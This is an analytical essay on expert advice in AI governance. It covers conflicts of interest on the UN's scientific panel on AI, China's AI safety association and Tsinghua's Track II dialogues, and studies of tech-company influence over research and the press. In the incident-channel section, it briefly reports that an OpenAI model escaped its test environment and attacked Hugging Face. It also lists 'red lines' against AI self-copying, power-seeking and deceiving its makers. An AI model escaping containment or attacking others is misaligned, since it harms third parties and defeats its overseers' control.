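The government told the Lords that the advisory board has no role in choosing which projects get money. If that safeguard works as described, Bengio did not help pick his own project. But advisers also guide the fund's priorities, and the government opened the first call for proposals on the day it announced the board. In that answer, the minister did not say whether the members had helped design the call or what interests they had declared.

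Kahl objects that each institution checks only its own decision, though he makes no allegation against Bengio. A procurement officer looks at the contract and a grant panel at the applications, but nobody looks at the two together. Kahl also counts Bengio's roles on the EU's scientific panel for the AI Act and as an adviser to the Canadian government. Each appointment adds to the reputation that makes the next one look natural, so five governments choosing Bengio may amount to fewer than five independent judgements of him.

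The UN panel's first report, in July 2026, repeats the "evidence dilemma" from the International AI Safety Report. Officials and experts at a meeting that month, summarised by Tanner and colleagues, saw the two reports' shared concerns, such as biological weapons, lost jobs and deepfakes, as a sign that international views on AI were converging. Some of that agreement is real, but the two reports are poor evidence of it because the same person chaired both. Haas advised researchers to follow the members of an expert group from post to post, which is unusually easy in this case.

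### Choosing the UN panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 to assess research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects outside the military. An open call by the Secretary-General, António Guterres, drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN's digital technology office and UNESCO reviewed the candidates, according to Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. The Assembly then appointed the 40 people on his list to three-year terms.

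The United States objected to what its representative called "the nontransparent way" the panel was chosen, Inquirer Plus reported. Ukraine abstained, citing the Russian member's position at a state-owned bank as a potential conflict of interest, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. The member, Andrei Neznamov, is a managing director at Sberbank, responsible for its work on "human-centric AI". He also chairs Russia's national commission on AI ethics.

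Five of the panel's 40 members work for companies that develop AI models. Neznamov works for Sberbank, and the United Nations' *Panel Members* page also lists Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind, Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Microsoft, Maximilian Nickel of Meta and Silvio Savarese, who is chief scientist of Salesforce as well as a Stanford professor. Others have their own companies, but nobody on the list works for OpenAI or Anthropic.

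The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) bars UN employees from the panel and limits any one employer or country to two members, but it doesn't exclude company staff. Candidates must disclose their financial, professional and personal interests, and members must keep doing so. A draft that the United Nations (2025) circulated in June only encouraged disclosure, but negotiators made it mandatory.

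Members of the UN panel aren't paid for the work, according to Citizen Portal's summary of a UN press conference. This deters people who would join for the money, but it also means that Google is in effect paying for the time Barral spends assessing an industry that Google helps to lead. Universities likewise pay for the time of the academics on the panel, but they have less at stake in its findings.

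The resolution says almost nothing about what should follow a disclosure. Governments settled for a vague text because they couldn't agree on detailed operating principles, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. According to the same article, states were unwilling to make the UN's digital technology office the secretariat and looked to a wider group of UN agencies. In practice, the head of that office, Amandeep Singh Gill, coordinates the secretariat, and his staff handle its fundraising. However, the UN does not review the panel's findings, and the three drafters answer to the panel on substance.

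### The first report and its critics

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its preliminary report in July, after about three months' work that included one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. The co-chairs declined to recommend policies, arguing that recommendations would politicise the evidence. The panel warns that developers lack reliable ways to keep control of highly autonomous systems, and that a few firms and two countries dominate the technology. The report represents a "broad consensus", and no member is expected to endorse every point.

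Virginia Dignum, who had warned German universities about ethics washing in 2019, was among the first to attack the UN panel's preliminary report. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, argued that the General Assembly had asked for an account of scientific disagreements as well as agreements, but the report presented a consensus that smoothed over the disagreements. The panel named its donors but not the amounts or conditions, and it published no member's declaration of interests. It also criticised companies for testing their own systems, while the panel itself relied on evidence from those companies and their associates.

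The point about disagreement is the strongest. A panel of 40 people from different disciplines and political systems must have disagreed on some questions. Bengio's 2025 report involved more than twice as many experts and described where they disagreed, though its writers had more time. The point about evidence is harder to act on, because only the developers can see much of what happens inside their models. Without their data, the panel could have said little about the newest models.

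Tucker and colleagues also complain that the report puts frontier AI and catastrophe ahead of the harms of existing systems, a priority that matches the research interests of some prominent members. The text only partly supports this complaint. Its summary of risks begins with sexual abuse images, chatbots linked to deaths, and disinformation, then turns to catastrophe. The panel's planned briefs are on the environment, child safety and whether governance measures work. Still, outsiders cannot tell how the members ranked their topics, and the critics were right to ask for an explanation.

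The article disclosed that Dignum had sat on the UN body that proposed the panel. Tech Policy Press, which published this criticism of the panel, disclosed a grant from the Omidyar Network, whose fund also helps to pay for the panel. Pierre Omidyar's money has also paid for the Harvard and MIT work on AI ethics and for the news site that attacked it.

### Donors and conflicts

On 25 September 2026, the journalist Nafeez Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had "close ties to donors who financed the AI giants they have assessed", namely OpenAI and Anthropic. The UN acknowledged conflicts of interest in response.

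The panel's donors are three governments and the Omidyar Network Fund, but its members also have donors in their other jobs. On the public record, the link to OpenAI and Anthropic that is easiest to trace runs through those other donors. In 2025, the first backers of Bengio's laboratory, LawZero, included Open Philanthropy, which has links to both companies, and Jaan Tallinn, an Anthropic investor. Bengio therefore co-chairs an assessment of companies in which people who support his laboratory have had a financial interest.

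It is less clear which way that interest would push him. Tallinn signed the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, which would have cost Anthropic money. The panel's warnings about uncontrollable AI might help a company that markets itself as careful, but they might also bring regulation that hurts it. Bengio was giving similar warnings before LawZero existed, so it seems more likely that donors chose a famous scientist who already shared their fears than that they bought his opinions.

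With five members on company payrolls, the panel was bound to have some conflicts of interest, so the UN's acknowledgement of them is not much of an admission. Kahl writes that officials assessed the candidates' declarations before nomination and agreed on remedies where necessary, including recusal from certain discussions. He offers the panel as an example of how to manage conflicts well. But recusal can reassure people only if they know about it, and readers of the July report can't tell which members had conflicts, or whether Barral, for example, stayed out of passages that bear on Google.

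Attention to donors has also distracted from companies' more direct route to governments. In June 2026 France invited the heads of AI companies to lunch with the G7 leaders. In July the ITU, which had reviewed the UN panel's candidates and supplies some of its staff, helped launch a commission that pairs heads of state with executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic. Tanner and colleagues treat this as a trend in international governance. A company with direct access to heads of state has little need of a friendly professor on a scientific panel. The panel matters much more to campaigners without that access and to governments that can't test a model themselves.

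### Could a conference do better?

Bommasani has worked on the EU code, Bengio's report and the California report. In 2025 he argued that NeurIPS, the top academic conference on AI, should lead the search for scientific consensus on AI policy. More than 16,000 people attended NeurIPS in person in 2024, and it received over 25,000 paper submissions in 2025.

Bommasani's case rests on a distinction between three jobs. Universities and companies produce evidence. Bengio's report pulls it together, which Bommasani thinks it does better than anything else. The third job is getting scientists to agree on what the evidence means, and he could find no body that did. The AI summits couldn't, because they change with the politics. At the 2023 summit the American vice-president, Kamala Harris, promised to address the full range of AI risks, but in 2025 her successor, JD Vance, told the Paris summit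 he had come to talk about opportunity instead. Bommasani wrote before the UN panel existed, and in a later footnote he doubted that it would survive President Trump's hostility.

He took the IPCC as his model. Governments and organisations nominate experts, and a committee selects authors to balance disciplines and regions. The authors meet repeatedly and argue until they agree, without voting. Where they can't agree, they can record dissent, and they use a fixed vocabulary tied to probabilities so that a word like "likely" always means the same thing. Tucker and colleagues recommended the same kind of vocabulary to the UN panel a few months later.

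A conference would be more independent of governments than any of the other three processes, because no minister would appoint the authors and no assembly could abolish the process. It would probably be less independent of companies. Bommasani concedes that many attendees come from industry, that industry people help lead the conference, and that NeurIPS depends heavily on industry money. He thinks the conference can manage this as it already manages conflicts of interest in reviewing papers.

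Conflicts of interest are easier to manage in paper review than in a policy debate at a conference. When a reviewer has a tie to an author, the organisers find another reviewer, which works because ties between any two people are rare. In a debate on whether governments should license large models, a big share of attendees work for, have worked for or hope to work for a company with a position on licensing, and the organisers can't replace them all. The UN allows any employer at most two of its panel's 40 members, but a company can send hundreds of people to NeurIPS.

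Smaller conferences on the harms of algorithms take company sponsorship too, and Birhane and colleagues note that many of these conferences' organisers and participants are employed by the same companies. Computer scientists would also dominate a consensus reached at NeurIPS. They know whether a safety test works, but a labour lawyer or a patient group may know better whether it covers the harm that matters.

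The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, by contrast, would have kept anyone with direct ties to industry or government off the main committee and heard from companies and civil society through two separate councils. Working groups could have included up to three experts with industry ties. The committee rule would have excluded the five company employees now on the UN panel, and with them people who know how the largest models work. It wouldn't obviously have excluded Bengio, whose tie to Anthropic is through a donor who has invested in the company.

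Publishing each person's interests would deal with both kinds of tie without requiring anyone to leave. The European Medicines Agency already does this for its scientific experts in a public, searchable database. The IPCC collects declarations but keeps them confidential. Copying its rules, as Bommasani suggests, would therefore leave readers of a NeurIPS report knowing no more about these interests than readers of the UN's report.

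## Tsinghua University and China's AI safety diplomacy

Tsinghua University, where several of China's best-known AI scientists and policy scholars work, is the main point of contact between Chinese experts on AI risk and their counterparts abroad. It does some of the same work as CSET, GovAI and Stanford HAI, but it depends on the state. For a professor in Beijing, the tie that matters most is usually to the government, rather than the shares, grants and outside jobs that a conflict-of-interest form asks about, and foreign readers already know about it.

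University presidents in China are generally Communist Party officials, and research priorities stay in line with national ones, according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a study for the Carnegie Endowment. The state also signals how much advice it wants. Between 2013 and 2016 it encouraged scholars with generous funding and a fairly open academic climate, then tightened ideological control, according to the security website War on the Rocks. Some centres present service to the state as their purpose. At Fudan University in Shanghai, the president introduced the first journal issue of the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (2026) by recalling the university's emphasis on "serving national strategies" and the city government's strong support for the centre.

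An institute in Washington gains credibility by keeping its distance from companies and donors, but foreigners who meet Tsinghua professors often want them to be close to the government, because a warning given to an adviser of the State Council (China's cabinet) may reach the cabinet. That closeness also leaves the foreigners unsure whose opinion they are hearing in return. *Whispering advice, roaring praises*, a report by MERICS, a German research institute on China, warns that foreign partners who don't understand how Chinese think tanks work may absorb official messaging without noticing.

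The Chinese government can decide who talks to foreigners about sensitive subjects, so a Chinese broker works with permission that the government can withdraw. Western campaigners, by contrast, are free to meet officials but lack the contacts.

### Two think tanks, one closer to the ministry

*Navigating the In-Between Space* (Zhang, 2025) examines how two Chinese think tanks influence AI governance. One is Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), led by Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs. The other is the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research body under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology.

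Zhang's approach comes from research on how people learn at work. A community of practice is a group of people who do the same kind of thing, interact regularly, and so come to share habits, vocabulary and standards for good work. Officials who draft AI rules could form one such community, and engineers who test models another. Unlike an epistemic community, a community of practice doesn't need a common policy aim. Its members can disagree about what the law should be and still understand one another easily.

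Outsiders have trouble with terms such as *anquan*, a Chinese word that means both safety and security. Officials have mostly used it for public order and social stability, while an AI researcher may mean that a model stays under human control. Someone who takes part in both communities can explain each to the other. Zhang calls organisations in this position boundary brokers, and finds that CAICT and CISS connect the Chinese government, companies and academia, and in some cases foreign communities.

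Zhang finds that the two think tanks exert influence in "subtly distinct ways" because they differ in organisational type and in their relationship with the government. In December 2024, for example, an industry alliance run from CAICT published safety commitments signed by 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. The commitments closely followed those that AI developers from several countries had made at a summit in Seoul that May. A university centre such as CISS would struggle to get so many companies to sign, but it can discuss nuclear weapons with former American officials without committing a ministry to what its staff say.

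Two prominent organisations can show how this kind of brokerage works, but not how common it is or what officials would have done without it. Zhang also names no trade unions, consumer bodies or campaigners, which Western institutes were already neglecting.

### How the scientists got their institute

In February 2025, Chinese scholars launched the China AI Safety and Development Association at a side event of the Paris AI summit. They described it as China's equivalent of the AI safety institutes in Britain and the United States. Singer and colleagues traced its origins using dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media reports and party documents.

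Several of the people behind it had worried about advanced AI for years. Andrew Yao, a Tsinghua computer scientist and China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, told a Shanghai conference in 2024 that people had found a way to create a far more powerful species and would be eliminated if they did nothing. Xue Lan, who advises the State Council and heads Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, had chaired the advisory body behind a 2021 set of ethical norms that said AI must always stay under human control. Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, had warned the UN Security Council about the risk of human extinction from AI.

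Chinese policy institutes got their chance after the Bletchley summit of November 2023, where Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes. At a Beijing conference in June 2024, Chinese panellists welcomed the idea of a Chinese one. The next month, the party leadership called for a system to supervise AI safety, without specifying which risks. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then competed to become China's institute, and websites appeared for supposed national institutes that the government had not announced.

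The association brought together eight leading organisations: Tsinghua and Peking universities, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, CAICT, and a second research body under the industry ministry. Its address and telephone number are at Tsinghua. Singer and colleagues see the network as a way for the government to avoid choosing a winner and keep its options open. It also costs little. When they wrote, the association had no budget or staff of its own and its website was only in English, whereas Britain's institute had started with about £50 million a year and over 100 staff. Canada, France and India had also spread the work over existing organisations, so the design is not unique to one-party states.

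The association's main job is to represent China abroad. It doesn't test models, though some members do, and it can't require a Chinese company to do anything. Its name puts "safety" before "development" in English but after it in Chinese. Singer and colleagues think the government backed it mainly to take part in international discussions, while the scientists wanted a platform for concerns they sincerely held, which is the kind of bargain Haas expected.

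In an article about the launch, Fu Ying, who became the association's public champion, disputed Yoshua Bengio's warnings about open models, arguing that their openness makes problems easier to find. This position suits Chinese industry, since many leading developers of open models are Chinese. She may well believe it, as plenty of Western researchers say the same. But a Chinese expert could show independence most clearly on this issue, and she sided with China.

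### What had changed by late 2026

The association still exists, and its status is a little clearer. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, a later article in AI Frontiers by the Carnegie study's authors, reports that an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, China's powerful planning agency, had publicly confirmed that the government backs it.

In July 2026 the association held a closed evening meeting in Shanghai during the World AI Conference, with three Tsinghua centres among the co-hosts. More than 70 people came, including conference delegates from Britain, the United States and India and science officials from foreign embassies. Yao presented his team's work on testing advanced models. The Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026) describes the association as "representing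 China" in its dealings with foreign safety institutes. Representing one side makes it closer to a diplomatic mission than to a broker, even if its professors also bring ideas back to China.

Observers disagree about whether those ideas reach policy, even within one report, *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026). The analyst Paul Triolo describes a division of labour in which the Shanghai AI Laboratory builds the tools for testing models while Tsinghua and Zeng's institute work out which risks to test for. He calls President Xi Jinping's conference remarks on safety groundbreaking, and a safety researcher at the event joked that they "could have been written by me". Alvin Graylin, who attended the conference, heard from people close to the regulators that safety still means mainly control of information. He found that AI companies treated safety as a compliance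 matter and rarely worked on loss of control.

Both descriptions can be accurate, since a leader's speech can go beyond what regulators check. The speech is weak evidence of the association's influence, because Xi's Politburo, the party's top leadership body, had already warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" from AI at a study session in April 2025. The association was then two months old. If scientists persuaded the leadership, they probably did so earlier and as individuals.

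### Talks without governments

Tsinghua's foreign contacts rest on Track II dialogue, meetings of experts and former officials who don't speak for their governments. CISS and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, have run one on AI and national security since October 2019. *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* (Hass and Kahl, 2024) reports that two private philanthropies, the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, paid for it and that the two sides met in neutral countries. Both sides included former officials. Ryan Hass had handled China policy in the Obama White House, and Colin Kahl had been a senior Pentagon official.

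CISS staff report in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) that the dialogue had met 14 times by June 2026. The dialogue's output is modest, consisting of research reports and glossaries that set out how each side defines terms such as "loss of control". David Edelman, an American participant who has worked in government, argued in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that such talks let people explore ideas while governments keep "total deniability", and that officials don't have time for 100-hour dialogues. He and Hass have an interest in defending a project they work on, but Hass admitted that some rounds seemed to make no progress.

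Computer scientists have their own series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Yao is one of its main conveners, and an American non-profit, the Safe AI Forum, organises it. Its March 2024 meeting in Beijing produced a statement setting five "red lines" for AI systems: they should not copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on their own, or deceive their makers about any of this. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), a prize essay by Yaqi Li, a recent graduate in international relations, names Open Philanthropy among the main funders of unofficial US-China research on AI. The selection effect may therefore come from both sides, with Western donors paying for talks about catastrophe and the Chinese government allowing experts to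 attend when the subject suits it.

The term "red lines" reappeared a year later in the document that the association presented in Paris, which called for scientific consensus on "risks and red lines" and for early warning of AI systems that might threaten human existence. The Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute co-hosted both the Paris launch and a later round of the scientists' dialogues, and Yao belongs to both efforts. The experts had reused their own wording in the second document, with the government's approval.

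The dialogue's results match a decision by national leaders most closely on nuclear weapons. Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* lists among those results an agreement to stress human control over nuclear decisions. In November 2024 Xi and President Biden affirmed that people, rather than AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. By mid-2026 this was still the only concrete understanding on AI between the two governments, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. The United States had already adopted the principle for itself in 2022, so the experts can't have persuaded Washington of it through the dialogue. They may have helped to persuade Beijing, but the records that could show this are not public.

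### The incident channel

A second possible trace dates from September 2026, when China and the United States agreed during Xi's visit to Washington to set up a channel for AI incidents and hold regular talks, as Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced. Before President Trump visited Beijing that May, Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, had urged the two countries to strengthen communication about major AI incidents because one government might mistake a malfunction in the other's system for an attack.

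Xiao was one of several people with the idea. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren proposed a standing arrangement modelled on the one the two navies use, and Graylin heard a similar proposal in Shanghai in July. Governments also had a more direct reason to act, because an OpenAI model had escaped from its test environment that summer and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Tsinghua's experts had helped keep the subject under discussion while official talks lapsed for more than two years, but the agreement might well have happened without them.

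The official talks also now involve different people. China's foreign ministry, where Fu Ying had been a vice minister, led its side in the first official talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024. Hass called that meeting "shambolic" because the two sides arrived with different agendas. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that the first talks under Trump took place within the trade negotiations. Experts who had spent seven years getting to know diplomats and security officials may have fewer contacts among trade negotiators.

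The two governments described the September agreement differently. Xinhua, China's state news agency, wrote of a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, while the White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). As of mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what should follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next round as due that month.

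### Did rivalry sideline the experts?

In *Existential Risk*, a thesis at William & Mary, an American university, Kalish (2025) examines why the AI safety movement failed to gain lasting influence in the United States or China between 2015 and 2024. Kalish argues that the movement had many features of an epistemic community in both countries, but that competition between them limited what it could achieve. In the United States, the Biden administration was receptive at first, but political division, pressure to deregulate and the wish to deploy AI for strategic advantage later prevailed. In China, experts sat on official bodies and the state supported AI ethics principles, but policy put ideological conformity and national security first.

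The comparison is valuable because Haas recommended comparing countries. But several of the causes that Kalish names are domestic. Even without a Chinese competitor, American companies would have lobbied against rules, though they would have lacked one of their best arguments. China's rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and chatbots, issued from 2021 to 2023, mainly aimed to control information at home. Singer and colleagues attribute the softer final version of the chatbot rules to the Communist Party's desire for economic growth after the Covid lockdowns.

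Rivalry has also helped some experts. DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025) points out that the network of national safety institutes left China out at the start. This gave Beijing a reason to support the scientists who offered it a seat. In Washington, fear of China made CSET's research on chips useful to officials. Rivalry seems to have affected which of the experts' ideas governments adopted more than whether governments listened to them.

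### Who sets Washington's agenda

The China Focus essay goes further than Kalish about the American side. It claims that think tanks focused on competition with China dominate the AI policy debate in Washington, that they depend on government contracts and donors close to the defence industry, and that safety researchers who meet Chinese colleagues work largely apart from them. The essay gives no figures on funding, testimony or citations.

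In 2025 the US government took the word "safety" out of the name of its AI institute, and that September Trump's science adviser rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI at the UN Security Council. These decisions support the claim that the administration preferred competition, but they don't show that think tanks persuaded it. Trump had been elected on a promise to deregulate and needed little persuading.

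The division into two camps is also too simple. CSET, which Open Philanthropy funded, did as much as any institute to advance the chip controls. RAND depends largely on government contracts, but it hired Matheny, CSET's first director, to run it. Some of the same people argued for both staying ahead of China and caution, and officials adopted the first argument more readily.

The essay also predicted there might be no bilateral framework on AI under this administration, and Trump agreed to one within months. Security competition still appears to have more influence on Washington, since the chip controls remained while the incident channel had no announced staff. But fear of an accident involving the other side's AI is also a security concern, which gives safety researchers a way to join that discussion.

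### What outsiders can't see

Outsiders could read successive drafts of the EU code, the amendments to California's bill and the paperwork for Ben Buchanan's secondment. There is no comparable record for Tsinghua. Chinese scholars can advise the leadership in private, and outsiders cannot tell which reports officials read, whom they ignored, or which department pressed for the association and why.

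The test of whether an institute publishes against its funder's interests is also much less useful here. A Tsinghua professor who thinks the government is neglecting AI risk would probably say so privately, so one who is silent in public may agree with the government, be cautious or be arguing in private. A concession to the Americans in a closed meeting is just as hard to interpret, because it could be a personal opinion or a position that a ministry wants to test. Chinese experts face a similar difficulty with former American officials, although they can read what Congress and the American press say about those officials.

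Outsiders can compare what Chinese experts say to foreigners with what they say at home. Yao gave his warning about extinction at a Shanghai conference attended by Chinese officials and companies, which suggests that he means it. Outsiders can also check what companies do. Three Chinese developers signed the international commitments from the Seoul summit, which required them to publish safety frameworks, and AI Frontiers reported in 2025 that none had fulfilled the commitments. DeepSeek signed the Chinese version in 2024 but was not among the companies that renewed it under the association's name the following summer.

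## What studies of money, citations and public comments show

Famous institutes such as CSET, GovAI, Stanford HAI and Tsinghua's centres are a poor guide to the whole field. Some researchers have instead counted professors with company funding, citations to company-funded papers, channels of influence that experts mention in interviews, cases in the news, and references in letters to regulators. None of them counted policy institutes separately, so working out what their results imply for a centre like CSET takes some care.

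### Professors with company money

In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) compared how the largest technology companies fund universities with how tobacco companies once did. They looked at computer science faculty at four leading universities (Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley) and found that a large majority had at some point received funding or an award directly from one of the technology companies, or had worked for one.

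Abdalla and Abdalla thought the companies' money made them look socially responsible, gave them some say over events and decisions at the universities, and affected which questions individual scientists asked. It also let them "discover receptive academics who can be leveraged", which is the selection effect described from the company's side.

"At some point" is a very broad measure. It counts one small award the same as ten years of salary, and a tie that ended long ago the same as a current one. If nearly everyone in a department has had company money, the money can't explain why colleagues disagree, as Fei-Fei Li of Stanford and Stuart Russell of Berkeley did over California's SB 1047. To learn anything about influence, a researcher would need to know the sums, the dates, and whether the professor's subject touched the funder's business.

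### How often people cite company-funded papers

*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) examined 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences up to 2022, using their acknowledgements to identify the funders. Companies funded 0.6% of the papers in 1998, 4% in 2016 and 11% in 2020. The share fell to 9% in 2022, perhaps because companies had begun to publish important results on their own websites, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.

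| | Company funding | Public or non-profit funding | No funder named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 4,801 | 25,190 | 19,820 |
| Median citations | 86 | 44 | 10 |
| h5-index | 570 | 893 | 380 |
| h5-index as a share of papers | 12% | 4% | 2% |

The median company-funded paper had about twice as many citations as the median paper with public or charitable funding, and more than eight times as many as the median paper that named no funder.

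Gnewuch and Ruas put more weight on the last row, which is misleading. The h5-index is the largest number h such that h papers from a five-year period have at least h citations each. Dividing it by the number of papers doesn't give a comparable success rate, because each group has a different citation threshold. A company-funded paper needed 570 citations to count as a success, while a paper with public funding needed 893.

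They also describe company-funded research as insular, meaning that it tends to cite other company-funded research. It does so about two percentage points more than average, but the same tendency is stronger among publicly funded papers and among papers with no named funder. Company-funded papers also cite slightly newer work, with an average age of 4.8 years against 5.0 for unfunded papers.

The reason company-funded papers are cited so often is less clear. Money may buy better research, or companies may choose groups that were already doing well. Companies also release tools that other researchers then have to cite, such as PyTorch, Meta's programming library for machine learning. Still, the type of funding explains little about how often any single paper is cited. Its correlation with citations is 0.133, which when squared means it accounts for less than 2% of the variation.

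Acknowledgements leave out a lot of support, because authors forget to thank funders and may not think of free computing time or early access to a model as funding. A paper by a company's own staff, with no outside funder, would be counted as having no funder. The conferences also cover technical subjects, such as computer vision and language processing, so papers about licensing or liability would rarely appear there. Gnewuch and Ruas do cite an earlier finding closer to policy, that 59% of papers on AI's ethical and social implications in leading journals had at least one author with financial ties to big technology companies. This figure also counts ties and doesn't show whether those papers reached different conclusions from the other 41%.

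### Who holds the data

An institute that refuses all company donations still depends on evidence, much of which companies control. Measures of funding don't capture this dependence. Bak-Coleman and colleagues think this control sets technology apart from tobacco and oil, because technology products themselves record how people use them. A social media company learns about harm to its users through its normal operations, while outsiders have to ask for the data.

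Bak-Coleman and colleagues trace several ways in which a company can affect the evidence without anyone committing fraud:

- It can keep inconvenient internal research private, since confidentiality agreements bind its scientists and they need approval to publish.
- It can publish the studies that show benefits, and choose designs that are unlikely to detect harm.
- It can fund outside scientists whose approach already suits it, or fund research that points to other causes, as Coca-Cola did with work on exercise and obesity.
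- It can cut off independent researchers' data, or give data only to researchers it has approved.

The last of these, companies' control over data, is the best documented. In the mid-2010s most platforms let academics download large amounts of data, but restricted this after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained millions of Facebook users' data. Meta has since closed CrowdTangle, a tool researchers relied on to see what was spreading on Facebook. X, formerly Twitter, told some researchers to delete the data they already held or pay $42,000 a month. Platforms that do share data usually require researchers to delete anything the platform has itself removed, so studies systematically undercount the worst material.

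Cooperating with a company has its own problems. Researchers in Social Science One, a data-sharing scheme, waited almost two years for Facebook's data. After producing several papers, they learned that the data left out nearly half of the users whose political leanings Facebook had identified. The independent observer of Meta's study of the 2020 election, which it ran jointly with academics, called the arrangement "independence by permission". During the study, Meta introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content, which Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare to fitting filters on a factory's chimneys only while someone is measuring the smoke. Meta did not tell readers about the measures when the results came out.

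Almost all of these examples come from social media. The argument applies fairly well to AI developers too, since only they see most users' conversations and most tests of unreleased models. But Bak-Coleman and colleagues support their argument with examples and don't try to measure how common each practice is.

Meta's research website names more than a thousand people who have received the company's grants or fellowships, yet a search of a large publications database found only 472 papers by independent academics that acknowledged Meta's money. The gap suggests that some funding goes undisclosed, but it doesn't measure how much, because the first number counts people, the second counts papers, and some recipients may have published nothing that the grant paid for. Bak-Coleman and colleagues also found authors who disclosed company funding and then declared no competing interests, which suggests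 that many researchers don't regard the money as relevant.

### What the experts said

Influence over the agenda leaves few records, so Wei and colleagues asked people who had observed it which channels AI companies were using to influence US policy. They held 17 interviews in January and February 2024, mostly with Americans, and excluded anyone then working for a company that developed general-purpose AI.

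| Channel | Interviews that named it as important |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying, private meetings and dinners | 13 |
| Academic capture | 10 |
| Managing what information gets out | 9 |
| Status, such as officials' deference to famous executives | 7 |
| Influence over the press | 7 |

The interviewees described several ways companies influenced the agenda. Companies told officials that regulation would make America lose a race with China, held workshops that defined which harms mattered, and steered discussions into engineering detail, where they knew more than anyone else present. A former congressional staffer compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics. An ethics researcher complained that companies treated demographic variety in AI-generated images as the main ethical issue, which drew attention away from jobs and inequality.

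Interviewees told Wei and colleagues that company money could shape research agendas at universities, and three of them thought that similar things could happen in think tanks. Those three opinions about what could happen are the study's most direct evidence on policy institutes.

The numbers are counts of how many interviewees mentioned each channel. They don't measure its effect, so a channel that 15 people mentioned could still be weak. The interviewer showed each person a table of possible mechanisms before asking which ones mattered, so the results partly reflect what was on the list. Eight of the 17 interviewees worked at think tanks, where they were well placed to see companies at work but had less reason to dwell on their own employers' dependence on donors.

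Most interviewees did not believe that companies had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI. People who quote the figures of 15 and 10 often leave this out. When interviewees described what capture would look like, most feared weak rules or none. Only three talked about companies using regulation to keep out competitors, which was critics' most common charge against licensing.

### A hundred news articles

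Birhane and colleagues looked for influence in the press. They built a list of 27 mechanisms in five groups, from lobbying and bribery to sponsoring research and exaggerating what a technology can do. Two people then read each of 100 news articles and marked the mechanisms they saw. They found 249 instances, and 89 of the articles had at least one.

This finding does not mean that 89% of AI policy involves capture. Birhane and colleagues write that they do not seek to measure how much capture occurs. The team chose articles because they were about regulation. Twenty-five came from a private forum where researchers had been sharing stories about the subject. The other 75 were Reuters articles from around the dates of the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France, and the team had filtered their headlines for words such as "antitrust" and "musk".

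The results depended heavily on the choice of articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the stories from the forum but 3% of those from Reuters, and the revolving door between government and industry appeared in 24% and 5%, respectively. Neither lobbying figure reveals much about how common lobbying is, because Reuters doesn't report every lobbying meeting.

The two readers also often disagreed. Before discussing their answers, they had marked exactly the same mechanisms in 21 articles and had no mechanisms in common in 35. They then talked through the differences and dropped any label if they could not agree that the evidence for it was good enough. This is a reasonable way to refine a list of definitions, but another team might have reached a very different total.

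The study by Birhane and colleagues is more useful on language. Forty-nine of the articles contained an argument justifying a company's position, most often that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles) or that it is red tape (15). Officials sometimes repeated these arguments. The study also cites research on whom the press quotes. In one analysis, 67% of the quotations in The New York Times' coverage of AI came from technology companies and 6% from civil society. A policy institute that wants to put a different question on the agenda has to compete with that coverage.

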